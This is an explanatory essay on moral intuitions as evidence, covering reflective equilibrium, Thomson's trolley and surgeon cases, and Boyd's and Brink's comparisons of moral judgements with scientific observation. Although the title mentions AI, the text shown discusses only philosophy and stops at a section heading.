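# Moral intuitions as evidence: the comparison with scientific observation, and what it means for AI

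## Moral intuitions, reflective equilibrium and moral realism

Moral epistemology is the study of whether anyone knows anything about right and wrong and, if so, how. In the 1980s the American philosophers Richard Boyd and David Brink gave an answer modelled on science. They argued that people can discover moral facts by moving back and forth between judgements about particular cases and general theory until the two fit. The results depend heavily on the judgements about cases, because the process starts from them.

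Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, illustrates such a judgement with a surgeon who could save five dying patients by transplanting the organs of a healthy young man. The man has the right blood type but refuses to give up his organs. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not cut him up anyway to save the five. Her poll was informal, but few readers will feel much inclined to disagree, and most will reach the verdict well before they can give a reason for it.

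Such a verdict is a *moral intuition*: a moral judgement about a case that a person makes without working it out from premises. A *considered judgement* is a moral judgement that is stable, confident and made in conditions favourable to judging well. Those conditions exclude someone who is frightened, is badly informed or stands to inherit from one of the five patients. A judgement can be one without being the other, although critics often treat the terms as synonyms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A half-asleep reader's snap verdict on the surgeon is an intuition but may not be a considered judgement. A magistrate's view of a sentence, settled after a week of argument, can be a considered judgement without being an intuition. The favourable conditions concern only how a person judges, so a person could in theory meet all of them and still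 judge that killing at random is a duty, as the philosophers Kelly and McGrath objected in 2010.

A *principle* is a general claim that covers many cases at once, including cases that nobody has yet thought about.

### One round of adjustment

Philippa Foot, the British philosopher whose trolley example started this discussion, held that killing one person is worse than letting five die. This principle would explain the verdict on the surgeon, who kills one person if he operates and lets five die if he refrains.

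Thomson found Foot's principle attractive, then tried it on another case. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen. The driver has fainted, but a bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one workman. Thomson judged that the bystander may throw the switch. But he would then be killing one person when he could have let five die, which Foot's principle forbids. Thomson could not keep both the principle and her judgement, and she gave up the principle.

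Thomson still had to explain why the surgeon does wrong, so she considered a second principle: his act might be wrong because he uses the young man. On her test, an agent uses a person if he could not have saved the five had that person vanished just before he acted. The surgeon meets this test, but the bystander does not. Thomson then changed the case so that the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of the one workman stops the trolley from reaching them. Here the bystander needs his victim as much as the surgeon does. Thomson admitted that some people feel more uneasy about this version, but she thought the bystander may still throw the switch, since an extra bit of track could hardly matter so much. The second principle was therefore, at best, too simple.

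When a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, reflective equilibrium does not require us to give up the principle. Thomson returned to the distinction between killing and letting die in a 2008 paper. Kamm reports, in a Tanner Lecture on the trolley problem, that Thomson by then thought the distinction might make the whole problem disappear. Accepting this would most naturally mean giving up the judgement about the bystander. Part of Kamm's aim in the lecture is to defend a position that Thomson had held earlier. No formula settles whether the principle or the judgement should give way, and almost nobody had tried to state the method in formal terms before Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a model of it in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*.

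Norman Daniels, the method's best-known defender, gives a gentler example of people revising a moral judgement in his earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Many people first think that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages, whereas people don't change race. If a health service applies a rule over whole lifetimes, the rule can treat the old and the young differently without leaving one person worse off than another. Some people then conclude that rationing by age might be acceptable in certain conditions. Daniels calls such a change a moral surprise or discovery.

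*Reflective equilibrium* is the state a person reaches at the end of this process, when they have adjusted their particular judgements and general principles to fit each other. The beliefs must be consistent, and some must also support or explain others, as Foot's principle would have explained the verdict on the surgeon if the principle had held up.

### From logic to ethics

The method began as an account of reasoning. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what could justify a rule of inference. As Daniels tells it, Goodman answered that people justify rules by their agreement with inferences they accept, and particular inferences by their agreement with rules they are unwilling to give up. For example, a gambler's inference that red is due after a run of black feels right to him, but he should drop it because it conflicts with rules that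 account for many inferences he would keep.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, had already proposed something similar for ethics in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He first described competent judges as people of normal intelligence who are reasonably well informed, open to argument, and able to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He then set seven conditions that their judgements had to meet to be collected.

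- The judge must be safe from any consequences of the verdict.
- The judge must have nothing to gain from it.
- The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably of a kind that comes up in ordinary life.
- The judge must have looked into the facts and heard all sides.
- The judge must feel certain.
- Other competent judges must reach the same verdict on similar cases.
- The judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle.

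The third condition would exclude the surgeon case because it is hypothetical. Moral philosophers have since mostly ignored that restriction. The seventh condition guards against circularity, because a judgement derived from a principle cannot test that principle.

Rawls thought a good principle could persuade people that some of their considered judgements are mistaken. He also wanted principles to settle new and disputed cases, and compared this loosely to the power of a scientific theory to predict unknown facts. His main comparison, though, was with inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a conclusion. This comparison is more cautious than it may look, because a logician who sorts good inferences from bad ones is codifying standards of reasoning and need not claim to detect anything. Treating a verdict on the surgeon as something like an instrument reading is a further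 step, which Rawls did not take in 1951. He said explicitly that the causes of the judgements were immaterial to his method. They might come from insight into special moral properties or from emotions with a social history. In his view, the objectivity of ethics depended only on whether a reasonable procedure existed for deciding between moral rules.

The name "reflective equilibrium" dates from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls also saw there that a person could reach a *narrow* reflective equilibrium just by matching principles to existing judgements and correcting a few irregularities. A utilitarian (who holds that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone's welfare) might arrive at one such equilibrium and a libertarian at another. The result resembles a grammar of someone's language. A linguist who has written down the rules behind a speaker's sentences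 does not ask whether the speaker ought to have that grammar, but in ethics, as Daniels observes, people want to know whether they ought to hold the principles they do.

In a *wide* reflective equilibrium, the person also weighs rival principles, the philosophical arguments for and against each, and background theories about subjects such as psychology, economics and what a person is. Any of these can force a revision. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, first published in 1979, Daniels argued against the common picture of a moral theory as a set of judgements plus a set of principles that generate them. He thought that without the third layer that background theories supply, justifying a theory becomes intractable unless one grants the judgements a privileged status.

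Background theories help only if they have some support apart from the judgements that the principles already fit. Suppose someone defends a ban on the surgeon's operation by appeal to a theory of persons, and the only reason to believe the theory is that it implies that the operation is wrong. The theory then adds nothing to the original verdict. Daniels therefore required independent support, and he had a scientific parallel in mind. A generalisation that matches every observation so far may still be an accident, and connections with other well-supported theories are one way to tell whether it is a law.

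Daniels's reading of reflective equilibrium has been the most influential, but it differs from Rawls's. John Mikhail points out in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* that Rawls's version was partly psychological, an inquiry into the moral sense people actually have, and that Daniels deliberately removed the psychology.

### Finding moral facts or putting opinions in order

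Suppose someone reaches reflective equilibrium and still holds their original verdict on the surgeon. Have they discovered a fact about the operation, or only made their opinions consistent?

*Moral realism* is the view that there are moral facts and that they are largely independent of what anyone thinks about them. If realism is true, a society whose members all approved of the surgeon could all be wrong. Realists disagree about what sort of facts these are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* distinguishes three kinds: theological facts, such as facts about God's will, natural facts, which belong to the world that science studies, and facts of a special kind that are neither. *Naturalism* is the view that moral facts are natural facts, open to empirical study. Boyd and Brink hold both views, a position called "naturalist moral realism". A person can be a naturalist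 without being a realist in this sense. For example, a cultural relativist who holds that right actions are those that accord with a society's norms treats ethics as a branch of sociology, but also makes moral facts depend on what the society thinks.

Naturalists hope to take the mystery out of moral knowledge, but they face a difficulty that Sayre-McCord (2013) sets out in *Epistemology, Moral*. If a naturalist proposes that goodness is simply pleasure, psychologists can find out what gives people pleasure, but it is unclear how they could find out that goodness consists in pleasure. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1903 that a person can understand both words and still wonder whether a sadist's pleasure is good. Naturalists therefore need some way of learning which natural facts are the moral ones, and reflective equilibrium is the obvious candidate. They would see what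 the proposal implies about the sadist, then either revise it or accept the implication. But this procedure relies on a judgement about the sadist. Naturalists cannot replace intuitions with laboratory data at the outset, because they need moral judgements to decide which data matter.

*Constructivism* holds that moral principles are true because the correct procedure produces them, so there is no further fact that the procedure could miss. Rawls's theory of justice is the standard example. He imagines people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own class, talents or tastes, and he counts the principles they would choose as just, provided that these also match considered judgements in reflective equilibrium. A constructivist would say that the surgeon's operation is wrong because a sound procedure leads to a rule against it, whereas a realist would say that the procedure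 leads to that rule because the operation is wrong. Rawls himself was wary of claims about moral truth. In 1974 he wrote that the method of reflective equilibrium "is, if you wish, a kind of psychology" and does not presuppose that objective moral truths exist. Brink, and more tentatively Daniels, think that the method can give evidence of such truths.

Another dispute, independent of the one about moral facts, concerns the structure of justification. If one belief justifies a second, something has to justify the first, and this could go on forever. *Foundationalism* holds that the regress ends in beliefs that have some justification that doesn't come from other beliefs. Older foundationalists wanted these beliefs to be certain or self-evident, while modest ones accept foundations that later evidence can overturn. *Coherentism* holds that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the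 rest of what a person believes, rather than by a chain of support. Most philosophers read wide reflective equilibrium as a coherentist method, since every belief in it is open to revision. The modest foundationalist reading also has some support, because a principle, however elegant, changes the equilibrium only if the person deliberating judges it convincing.

Sayre-McCord describes a third position, reliabilism, which holds that a belief's justification depends on whether it responds to the facts in the right way. A coherentist who is also a realist may reject that definition of justification but still faces the underlying question of whether people's judgements about the surgeon would have been different if the moral facts had been different.

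### How much a judgement is worth as evidence

The *likelihood ratio* of a report measures this. It is the probability that someone would make the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim is false.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the milk has run out, which is odds of 1 to 4. Your flatmate looks in the fridge and tells you there is none. She says this 90% of the time when the milk has run out, and 3% of the time when there is some left, because she occasionally misses a carton. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 3, or 30. Multiplying the old odds by 30 gives 30 to 4, a probability of about 88%. Your other flatmate never looks in the fridge. He is convinced that the milk is always finished, and he says so on 90% of mornings whether or not there is any left. His likelihood ratio is 1, so his report alone would leave the probability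 at 20%, even if he is as sincere and confident as she is.

Confidence and stability, the marks of a considered judgement, therefore do not show a realist how strong the judgement is as evidence. Nearly everyone condemns the surgeon, but if they would do so even if the operation were permissible, the ratio is close to 1 and their agreement is almost no evidence that the operation is wrong. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer raises a similar doubt about a variant of the trolley case, in which someone must push a large man off a footbridge to save five people. Singer argues that people recoil from pushing him because close-range violence was a danger throughout human evolution, whereas killing someone by throwing a railway switch only recently became possible. If that is the whole explanation, people would recoil whether or not pushing is wrong.

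Attaching real numbers to a moral judgement is much harder than in the milk example, where someone can check the fridge. There is no independent record of which operations are wrong against which to score the judges. Many philosophers also think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, so "if the operation had been permissible" describes no possible world. We can still use the ratio to compare how strongly someone who does not yet know whether the operation is wrong should expect the verdict on each hypothesis. Constructivists have less trouble with the ratio. They think the outcome of a procedure that draws on considered judgements makes a principle true, so a considered judgement is already some guide to that outcome.

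In 1951 Rawls could set aside the causes of moral judgements because his kind of objectivity did not depend on them. A realist who offers the verdict on the surgeon as evidence has to consider its causes, since they largely determine whether the verdict would have been different if the operation had been permissible.

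## Boyd's version: intuition as trained judgement

Doubts about moral realism often start from the contrast between scientists, who test theories against observations, and moral philosophers, who seem to test theirs against intuitions. Those intuitions vary with people's upbringing, culture and the moral theories they already hold. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) did not deny that theory and upbringing shape moral intuitions. He replied that accepted theory shapes scientists' judgements too, and that scientists make discoveries anyway.

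Boyd defines moral realism to include the claim that ordinary moral reasoning, combined with scientific and everyday reasoning about facts, is in many circumstances a reliable way to improve moral knowledge. This addition is ambitious, because someone could believe in moral facts and still think that nobody can find them.

### How science relies on accepted theory

The argument starts from *scientific realism*. On this view, theories describe a world that exists independently of them, including things nobody can see, such as atoms, and ordinary scientific methods give approximate knowledge of it. A theory is *approximately true* if it is right in enough respects that further inquiry can correct the rest.

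Scientific methods are *theory-laden*, meaning that their content or reliability depends on theories that scientists already accept. A chemist who reads a mercury thermometer assumes that mercury expands evenly as it warms. If she learns from a better theory of heat where that assumption fails, she can correct her readings. Boyd points out that scientists routinely revise their measurement and detection procedures because of new theory, and that these revisions help science progress. Scientists also use accepted theory to choose problems, design experiments and decide how much a result counts for. In his view, no part of scientific method tests a theory without presupposing others.

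If the new theory of heat were badly mistaken, the chemist's corrections would make her readings worse. Boyd argues that the only scientifically plausible explanation of the method's reliability is that the theories behind it are approximately true. Such theories let scientists make roughly accurate measurements, which they use to find new facts and improve the theories. With better theories, they can then measure more accurately.

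If this is right, a hypothesis gains some support just from being plausible given theories scientists have already confirmed. Chemistry must also have needed some luck, because no method independent of theory could have told early chemists where to begin. In the seventeenth century they came to believe that matter consists of tiny particles, or corpuscles. Boyd thinks rational method in chemistry began with this belief rather than produced it.

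Boyd admits his account of science is controversial, and he leaves its defence to his earlier papers. Someone who thinks scientific theories are only tools for predicting observations, and don't describe unseen things, would reject his argument at the start.

On Boyd's account, scientists adjust their observations, theories and methods to one another, a procedure that he says "just is the method of reflective equilibrium". Critics of moral realism had asked how people could discover moral facts by trading off moral presuppositions against one another, which seemed more like a way of making a society's norms consistent. If scientists make discoveries by a similar procedure, moral philosophers' use of reflective equilibrium does not show that they are constructing the facts they claim to find.

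It does not show that they are discovering any, either. Astrologers can adjust their charts, predictions and principles until they all fit together. On Boyd's account, chemists did better because they happened to start from a theory that was right about something important and then checked their ideas against the world. He therefore has to argue that ethics resembles chemistry in both respects.

### A physicist's feel for a problem

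Science textbooks sometimes mention "physical intuition" or "scientific maturity". An experienced physicist may sense that a proposed solution is wrong before she finds the mistake. Students acquire this sense partly by learning explicit theory and partly by handling materials and working through standard examples of good research. Scientists can almost never state everything that influences such a judgement, and Boyd thinks their unstated understanding is sometimes ahead of current theory.

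He calls these verdicts *trained judgements*. They resemble perception because the expert does not reach them by explicit inference, or at least not by explicit inference alone. But their reliability, like that of a theoretical argument, depends on whether the theories that helped to form them are close to the truth.

Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, illustrates the point by comparing three people's hunches about a new chemical hypothesis. A distinguished chemistry professor's hunch is worth much more than Lenman's, and Lenman's is perhaps worth a little more than a Stone Age hunter's. The professor's advantage comes from training and experience. But chemists cannot rest a hypothesis on her hunch for ever and have to look for confirmation. Her training deserves trust only because earlier chemists also looked for confirmation.

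Boyd treats moral intuitions as trained judgements of this kind. They show a person's moral understanding at work, and they have a limited but legitimate role in moral inquiry because theory and observation can correct them. He denies that this role is foundational and says that intuitions "do not substitute for observations". The comparison between intuitions in ethics and observations in science does appear in his work, but as part of an objection to moral realism. Lenman notes that many people do give intuition the controlling role in ethics that observation has in science, though they tend not to be naturalists.

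The difference affects how much we should trust an intuition. Suppose the professor had learned chemistry from people who relied only on hunches, and who had themselves learned it from others who did the same. Her training would make her more confident without making her more reliable. For moral intuitions to deserve trust for the same reason scientific ones do, they have to be checked against something other than more intuitions.

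On this view, the almost universal verdict on Thomson's surgeon comes from people with a moral education, and its value as evidence depends on how good that education was. The number of people who agree cannot settle this, since most of them may have had similar training.

### Five conditions for the comparison

Boyd lists five conditions that an account of ethics must meet before a moral realist can borrow this defence from science.

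1. It must explain how moral reasoning began with a stock of moral beliefs that were approximately true in the relevant respects.
2. It must say what plays the role in moral reasoning that observation plays in science, and the answer must support realism rather than constructivism.
3. It must explain why moral properties such as goodness need *natural definitions*, which people have to discover, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and cannot simply lay down by convention.
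4. It must show that goodness has enough influence on how people use the word "good" for moral knowledge to grow.
5. It must explain why moral terms sometimes have no definite application, and the explanation must come from the nature of the subject.

Boyd doubts that anyone could show in the abstract that ethics meets these conditions. Scientific realists had to rely on particular findings, such as the atomic theory of matter and Darwin's account of how species form. Boyd therefore adopts a particular moral theory, *homeostatic consequentialism*, and argues that ethics would meet the conditions if that theory were true. Like other consequentialist theories, it judges actions by their effects. He offers it as a worked example and thinks several rival moral theories would probably serve as well.

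### What people observe

Boyd says that observation itself plays the role in ethics that it plays in science. If goodness is an ordinary natural property, he says, it would be odd if people could not study it by observation, the way they study other natural properties.

According to homeostatic consequentialism, goodness depends on the satisfaction of important human needs. Some of these needs are physical or medical, and Boyd thinks others probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's life, intellectual and artistic activity, and physical recreation. He leaves the full list to empirical research, which he expects to be difficult.

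People can observe many of these needs in ordinary ways. A doctor can see that a child is malnourished, and a prison psychologist can find out what months of isolation do to a prisoner. Boyd also counts self-observation, including introspection, so someone who notices that they are miserable in a job where they have no say has made a relevant observation. Psychologists, historians and social scientists already rely on such observations, and he sees no reason to hold ethics to a stricter standard.

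Observing other people often requires sympathy, the capacity to imagine oneself in someone else's position. Boyd argues that normal human beings depend on it to recognise how well others are doing and to predict how a change would affect them. Following David Hume, he adds that sympathy makes people care about others. Someone indifferent to others will therefore usually be worse at seeing what is good for them, which Boyd compares to a perceptual defect. He allows that other kinds of mind might judge human welfare without sympathy.

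Observation can also involve trained judgement, so Boyd's distinction between intuition and observation is less sharp than it first looks. A nurse may see at a glance that a patient is frightened when a visitor would miss it. But she is reporting something about the patient's state, which she can check by asking him or watching how he reacts when the doctor comes in.

The verdict on the surgeon is harder to check. An observer could establish that the young man needs to live and to control what happens to his body, and that the five patients also need to live. She might also find that people avoid hospitals where surgeons kill healthy visitors. She would still need a theory of how these facts bear on what the surgeon may do. Boyd says little about that because he confines himself to goodness. He thinks a consequentialist can derive obligation and justice from goodness, but he does not attempt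 to do so. His answer about observation therefore applies more directly to claims about what is good for people than to claims about what nobody may do to them.

### History as a moral experiment

Much of Boyd's evidence about human needs comes from history. He thinks moral knowledge is experimental because societies try out new arrangements and people can see what happens, although nobody designs these experiments.

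- People could explore their need for art only after some societies had become rich enough to give at least some classes the leisure to make and enjoy it.
- They could not have understood how political democracy helps to sustain other goods before the first limited democracies existed.
- What people learned from those democracies then equipped them to see how deeply wrong slavery was.
- The first socialist societies had begun to provide data on whether equality helps people to flourish.

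Progress in moral inquiry, as in physics, depends on outside conditions. Boyd notes that eighteenth-century physicists and chemists needed economic support and good enough instruments, and moral inquirers have to wait for suitable social conditions. Advances in economics or history can also help them understand what human beings are capable of.

These experiments are hard to interpret. A historian cannot rerun the rise of democracy without industrialisation, and Boyd accepts that people interpret the results using the moral understanding they already have. Most of the socialist governments in Eastern Europe fell within a few years of his paper, and people still disagree about how much their failure shows about equality. Critics add that people measure moral progress by their current morality.

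### Goodness as a cluster, like health

Observing needs gives people evidence about goodness only if goodness is related to needs. Boyd connects the two with the idea of a *homeostatic property cluster*, a group of properties that tend to occur together because some promote others or because underlying mechanisms keep them together. In biology, homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady.

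Boyd's example is health. A healthy person usually has energy, a good appetite, resistance to infection and freedom from pain. These go together because they affect one another. Someone who sleeps and eats well is better able to fight off an infection, and someone with a chronic infection may lose both sleep and appetite. There need not be a single property that every healthy person has and every unhealthy person lacks. People have to do research to find out which properties and mechanisms make up health, and medical theory sometimes overturns first impressions about who is healthier.

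Some comparisons have no answer even when all the facts are known. One person may have a weak heart and another bad lungs, and medical theory may not rank either as healthier. If researchers had to rank them anyway for a statistical study of treatments, Boyd says, they would try to choose a rule that did not favour any particular result. Their rule would add precision that health itself does not have. Similarly, populations halfway between an old biological species and a new one may not definitely belong to either.

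On Boyd's theory, moral goodness is a cluster of this kind. The important human goods support one another when people have them in moderation. Friendship, for example, can make cooperation easier and can also grow out of it. Social and psychological mechanisms also help hold the cluster together. Boyd thinks they probably include mutual respect, democracy, egalitarian social relations, customs of courtesy and access to education. The goods and the mechanisms together define moral goodness. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it tends to promote the goods or maintain the mechanisms.

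The cluster is social. Boyd claims that meeting one person's needs tends, in the right conditions, to help others meet theirs, so his theory is not a form of egoism. Thomson pointed out that this makes goodness more complicated than Boyd's general definition of a cluster allows, because some of the properties belong to individuals, others to relationships and others to whole societies. Boyd agreed, and replied that the same is true of species.

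Boyd compares good moral practice with good car design. Economy, performance, comfort and durability can conflict, but a competent engineer can get a reasonable amount of each, and a new technology may allow more of all of them. Similarly, a society with better institutions may have to sacrifice one good for another less often.

The health comparison explains why goodness would need a natural definition, and why there would sometimes be no definite answer to whether something is good. In ordinary life the goods mostly go together, so people who weigh them differently still tend to reach the same verdict. Philosophers' invented cases often separate the goods on purpose, and Boyd thinks some of those cases have no correct answer. Thomson's looped trolley track might be one, though Boyd does not discuss it.

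Other naturalists have found the comparison useful. Bloomfield argued in *Of Goodness and Healthiness* that moral goodness and physical health have the same status both in what they are and in how people know about them.

Health is an easier example than goodness, however, because few people dispute that medicine aims at health. Lenman accepts that once people have agreed that goodness is a certain natural property, the human sciences can find out which policies produce it. But he denies that observation can settle which natural property goodness is. Boyd calls his claim that goodness is the cluster a complex and controversial hypothesis, partly philosophical and partly empirical. He supports it with a theory of how words come to refer to things.

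### How the word "good" refers to goodness

Newton's followers talked about mass even though they were badly wrong about space and time. Boyd says they could do this because mass influenced how they used the word. They could measure it fairly well, they passed on roughly accurate beliefs about it, and they corrected some of their mistakes.

Boyd uses the term *epistemic access* for causal links between a property and the use of a term that tend to make what people say with the term true of that property. These links usually include a procedure for recognising easy cases, the teaching of roughly true beliefs, and a habit of deferring to experts. A term refers to a property when its use in a community provides significant epistemic access to that property and not to others.

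Some critics describe the theory differently. Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, present Boyd as holding that a moral term refers to a property through a historical chain of speakers going back to the word's first use. Such a chain could keep a word attached to a property even if nobody ever learned anything more about it, but Boyd requires that speakers tend, over time, to get things right. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* makes a similar complaint about discussions of an objection to Boyd, in which people on an imaginary planet use "good" much as we do but refer to a different property. It says these discussions typically give Boyd's epistemic condition too little attention.

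Boyd argues that human needs regulate the word "good" in this way. People's ideas about the good have changed in response to evidence about human needs and abilities. Translators also identify a foreign language's moral words by finding the ones people use to discuss human goods and harms. The translation evidence supports less than the historical evidence, because it suggests that moral talk is about welfare, but people could talk about welfare for centuries without their beliefs about it becoming any truer.

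The divine right of kings, a doctrine widely accepted in the sixteenth century, is a harder case for Boyd. The interests of kings and aristocrats, rather than the needs of everyone else, seem to explain why people believed in it. Boyd agrees about the doctrine's origin but replies that it could help a king only because people often used the language of rights to talk about real needs, so claiming a right carried some weight with them. He compares it to racist work on intelligence, which would be useless as propaganda if "intelligence" did not refer, in other contexts, to a real human trait.

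This reply explains how people can refer to goodness while holding badly distorted beliefs about it. It also means that people's ability to refer to goodness is weak evidence that their beliefs about it are reliable, since the sixteenth-century defenders of divine right used the same moral words as everyone else. To trust particular moral beliefs, people need some reason to think that needs rather than interests shaped them.

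### Why a rough start could be enough

A realist does not have to show that early moral beliefs were close to the truth. The corpuscular chemists of the seventeenth century were wrong about almost everything, but they were right that a substance's chemical properties depend on the basic properties of stable particles, and this pointed later chemists in a useful direction. In the Renaissance, some chemists had explained substances almost as if they were alive, and Boyd thinks modern chemistry could not have grown out of that approach.

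Boyd considers an objection from religion. Most people have probably believed that moral laws are God's laws. If goodness is a cluster of natural properties, they were profoundly mistaken about morality, so it may seem strange to call their moral beliefs approximately true. Boyd replies that before Darwin, nearly all biologists thought God had directly planned the bodies and behaviour of plants and animals, yet they still built up an enormous amount of knowledge about anatomy, physiology and behaviour, which Darwin relied on. Similarly, someone could be wrong about why cruelty is bad and still be good at recognising it.

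For ethics, the starting stock would be beliefs about human needs and the arrangements that help people meet them. Boyd asks whether, since about the time of the ancient Greek philosophers, these beliefs have been good enough for people to learn from new evidence and abandon some older views. He thinks this amounts to asking whether people can study human beings empirically at all, and that they plainly can, though with difficulty.

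The two questions are the same only if homeostatic consequentialism is true, which Boyd says he is assuming. A dictatorship might learn a lot about human needs and use that knowledge to control its population. Most people would say it had made progress in psychology but not in ethics. Boyd could reply that its rulers know what is good and do not care, but this reply relies on his definition of goodness.

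Boyd also argues that ethics had a better start than chemistry. Early thinkers explained nature by analogy with systems they already partly understood, such as machines. The analogy worked in chemistry because matter happened to be mechanical enough, and neither evolution nor psychology explains why anyone guessed correctly. But he thinks it is hardly an accident that people can recognise many of their own and others' basic needs, and that evolution probably also explains why they noticed some of the ways in which meeting one need helps with another. In this respect, he finds it easier to explain how moral knowledge is possible than how scientific knowledge is.

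Singer distrusts people's reluctance to push a man off a footbridge because it has an evolutionary origin. Boyd's argument shows that an evolutionary origin can also be a reason for trust, if evolution explains why people detect something real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) gives a similar example, which it credits to the philosopher David Copp. If being good just is promoting social cooperation, and people evolved to call things good only when they promote it, then evolution has made their judgements about goodness accurate. This argument also depends on a prior claim about what goodness is.

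It also supports some moral beliefs much better than others. Our ancestors obviously benefited from noticing that a child was hungry or a companion was hurt. It is less clear that they would have benefited from giving equal attention to the needs of strangers and enemies, or that anything in their lives made them reliable judges of when to sacrifice one person for five.

### Plausible, though perhaps not true

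Boyd argues that moral realism is plausible and deserves serious consideration, because a defensible moral theory would allow a realist to meet all five conditions. He does not claim to have shown that realism is true. In *Anti-Consequentialism and the Transcendence of the Good*, a reply to a later paper of Boyd's, his opponent Adams (2003) granted that Boyd's view was the most plausible and promising version of naturalist moral realism even before that paper's additions.

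Boyd's defence of moral realism may look circular, because he uses a moral theory, homeostatic consequentialism, to explain how people are in contact with moral facts. Someone who denies that there are such facts will not accept the explanation. In an addendum to the 1988 paper, Boyd replies that scientific realists are in the same position. They use current physics, which they take to describe real atoms, to explain how people can detect atoms. In his view, his explanation of people's contact with moral facts is one part of a larger account of knowledge, language and the history of inquiry, and people should compare the whole account with its rivals. He thinks the best evidence for moral realism that does not depend on any one moral theory is that moral disagreements about real cases seem to stem mostly from disagreements about non-moral facts.

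The addendum also describes the most plausible way moral realism could turn out to be false. Suppose no society can reconcile all the important human goods, and there are instead two or more stable ways to organise a society. Each supports its own morality but neglects some goods to a degree that people today would find unacceptable, and no economic or political change can fix this. The members of each society also come to feel most strongly the needs that their own morality emphasises. People arguing about what is good would then often have different arrangements in mind without realising it, and "good" would not refer to a single property.

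Boyd says that this would refute moral realism as he defines it, although moral words would still refer to real features of each society. He is optimistic that human goods fit together better than this, and acknowledges that his defence of realism depends on this optimism. He regards the unity of human goods as an empirical matter, so psychologists and historians could in principle prove him wrong.

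## Brink's version: considered judgements as counterparts of observations

David Brink makes the comparison that Boyd avoids. He thinks a considered judgement about a case can play much the same role in ethics as a perceptual report does in science. He argues for this in "A Coherentist Moral Epistemology", the fifth chapter of his *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989).

Earlier moral realists, such as Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross, were mostly foundationalists about ethics, a combination Brink calls intuitionism. Later philosophers found intuitionism mysterious and concluded that moral realism was false. Brink thinks they were wrong to blame realism, because in his view "intuitionism is no less plausible than foundationalism is generally". If foundationalism fails for physics as well as for ethics, its failure is no special reason to doubt that there are moral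 facts.

### The regress argument

As Yasenchuk (1995) explains in *A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism*, Brink argues that to be justified in holding a belief, a person also needs *second-order beliefs* about what kind of belief it is and why beliefs of that kind should be true. He concludes that no belief can justify itself. For example, a birdwatcher believes there was a heron on the river this morning because she saw it. A foundationalist might ask for no further justification, but Brink would. The birdwatcher can cite her beliefs that she saw the heron from ten metres away in daylight and that such sightings are usually right.

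Her second-order beliefs need support too. Brink's theory draws on the work of the American philosopher Laurence BonJour, and the University of Colorado's *Epistemology Notes* follow BonJour in listing four forms a chain of reasons could take. It could end in beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, end in beliefs that have no justification at all, go on for ever, or loop back on itself. Brink rules out self-justifying beliefs, and it is hard to see how an arbitrary stopping point or an endless chain could justify anything. The remaining option is the loop, which looks like circular reasoning.

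According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, hardly anyone holds that a large enough circle of reasons can justify a belief, and most coherentists make a more basic objection to the regress argument. Brink answers that chains of reasons only ever give partial justifications. When the birdwatcher answers her friend, she takes most of her beliefs for granted. A complete justification would depend on how well her belief fits with everything else she believes or might believe. Brink writes that justification "varies directly with the degree of coherence exhibited by the belief set" (quoted in Silverstein's 1994 review of *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*).

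The weakest step is the demand for second-order beliefs. A toddler who sees a dog seems to have good reason to think there is a dog, though she has no opinion about when eyesight is reliable. A modest foundationalist could say that seeing the dog is enough unless something counts against it. But adults give up perceptual beliefs when they learn the light was bad, so even a foundationalist should agree that beliefs about reliability can defeat a report.

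### What makes a moral judgement credible

*Initial credibility* is the support a judgement has before anyone counts its fit with other judgements. Yasenchuk reports that, for Brink, considered moral beliefs can have the same sort of initial credibility as ordinary perceptual judgements. People often form them in conditions they believe generally lead to true beliefs, just as the birdwatcher formed hers in good light. In *Common Sense and First Principles in Sidgwick's Methods* (online 2009), Brink describes considered judgements as more "informed, reflective, and stable" than others.

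In the surgeon case, relevant second-order beliefs might be that people judge badly when they have something to gain, are in a hurry, or don't know what the operation involves. A reader who has no stake in the outcome, understands the case, and still condemns the surgeon a week later has met the conditions. Her verdict has some credibility even before she compares it with any principle.

This credibility still comes from coherence. The verdict fits with her beliefs about when people judge well, which belong to the same system of beliefs and are also open to revision. So Brink does not give considered judgements the privileged position that foundationalists want. He treats coherence as evidence of truth, not as what makes a belief true. He concedes that even a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might be wildly false, which is the worry behind the isolation objection.

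The parallel with eyesight is weaker when we ask why the second-order beliefs are true. Opticians can test people's eyes with a chart because they know which letters are on it, and scientists can explain how light from a heron affects the eye. Yasenchuk objects that nobody has a comparable account of how moral facts cause people to make moral judgements. Without one, he argues, people have no good reason to believe their considered judgements are reliable.

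Brink could point out that calm, well-informed people make fewer mistakes about many subjects. This is a good reason to prefer their moral judgements to those of angry or ignorant people. But good conditions improve a person's performance only if she has some ability to begin with. A rested, sober and impartial person, for example, is no better than anyone else at predicting lottery numbers. Brink therefore also needs moral facts to help explain people's moral judgements, and he argues that they do.

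### Testing a principle against a verdict

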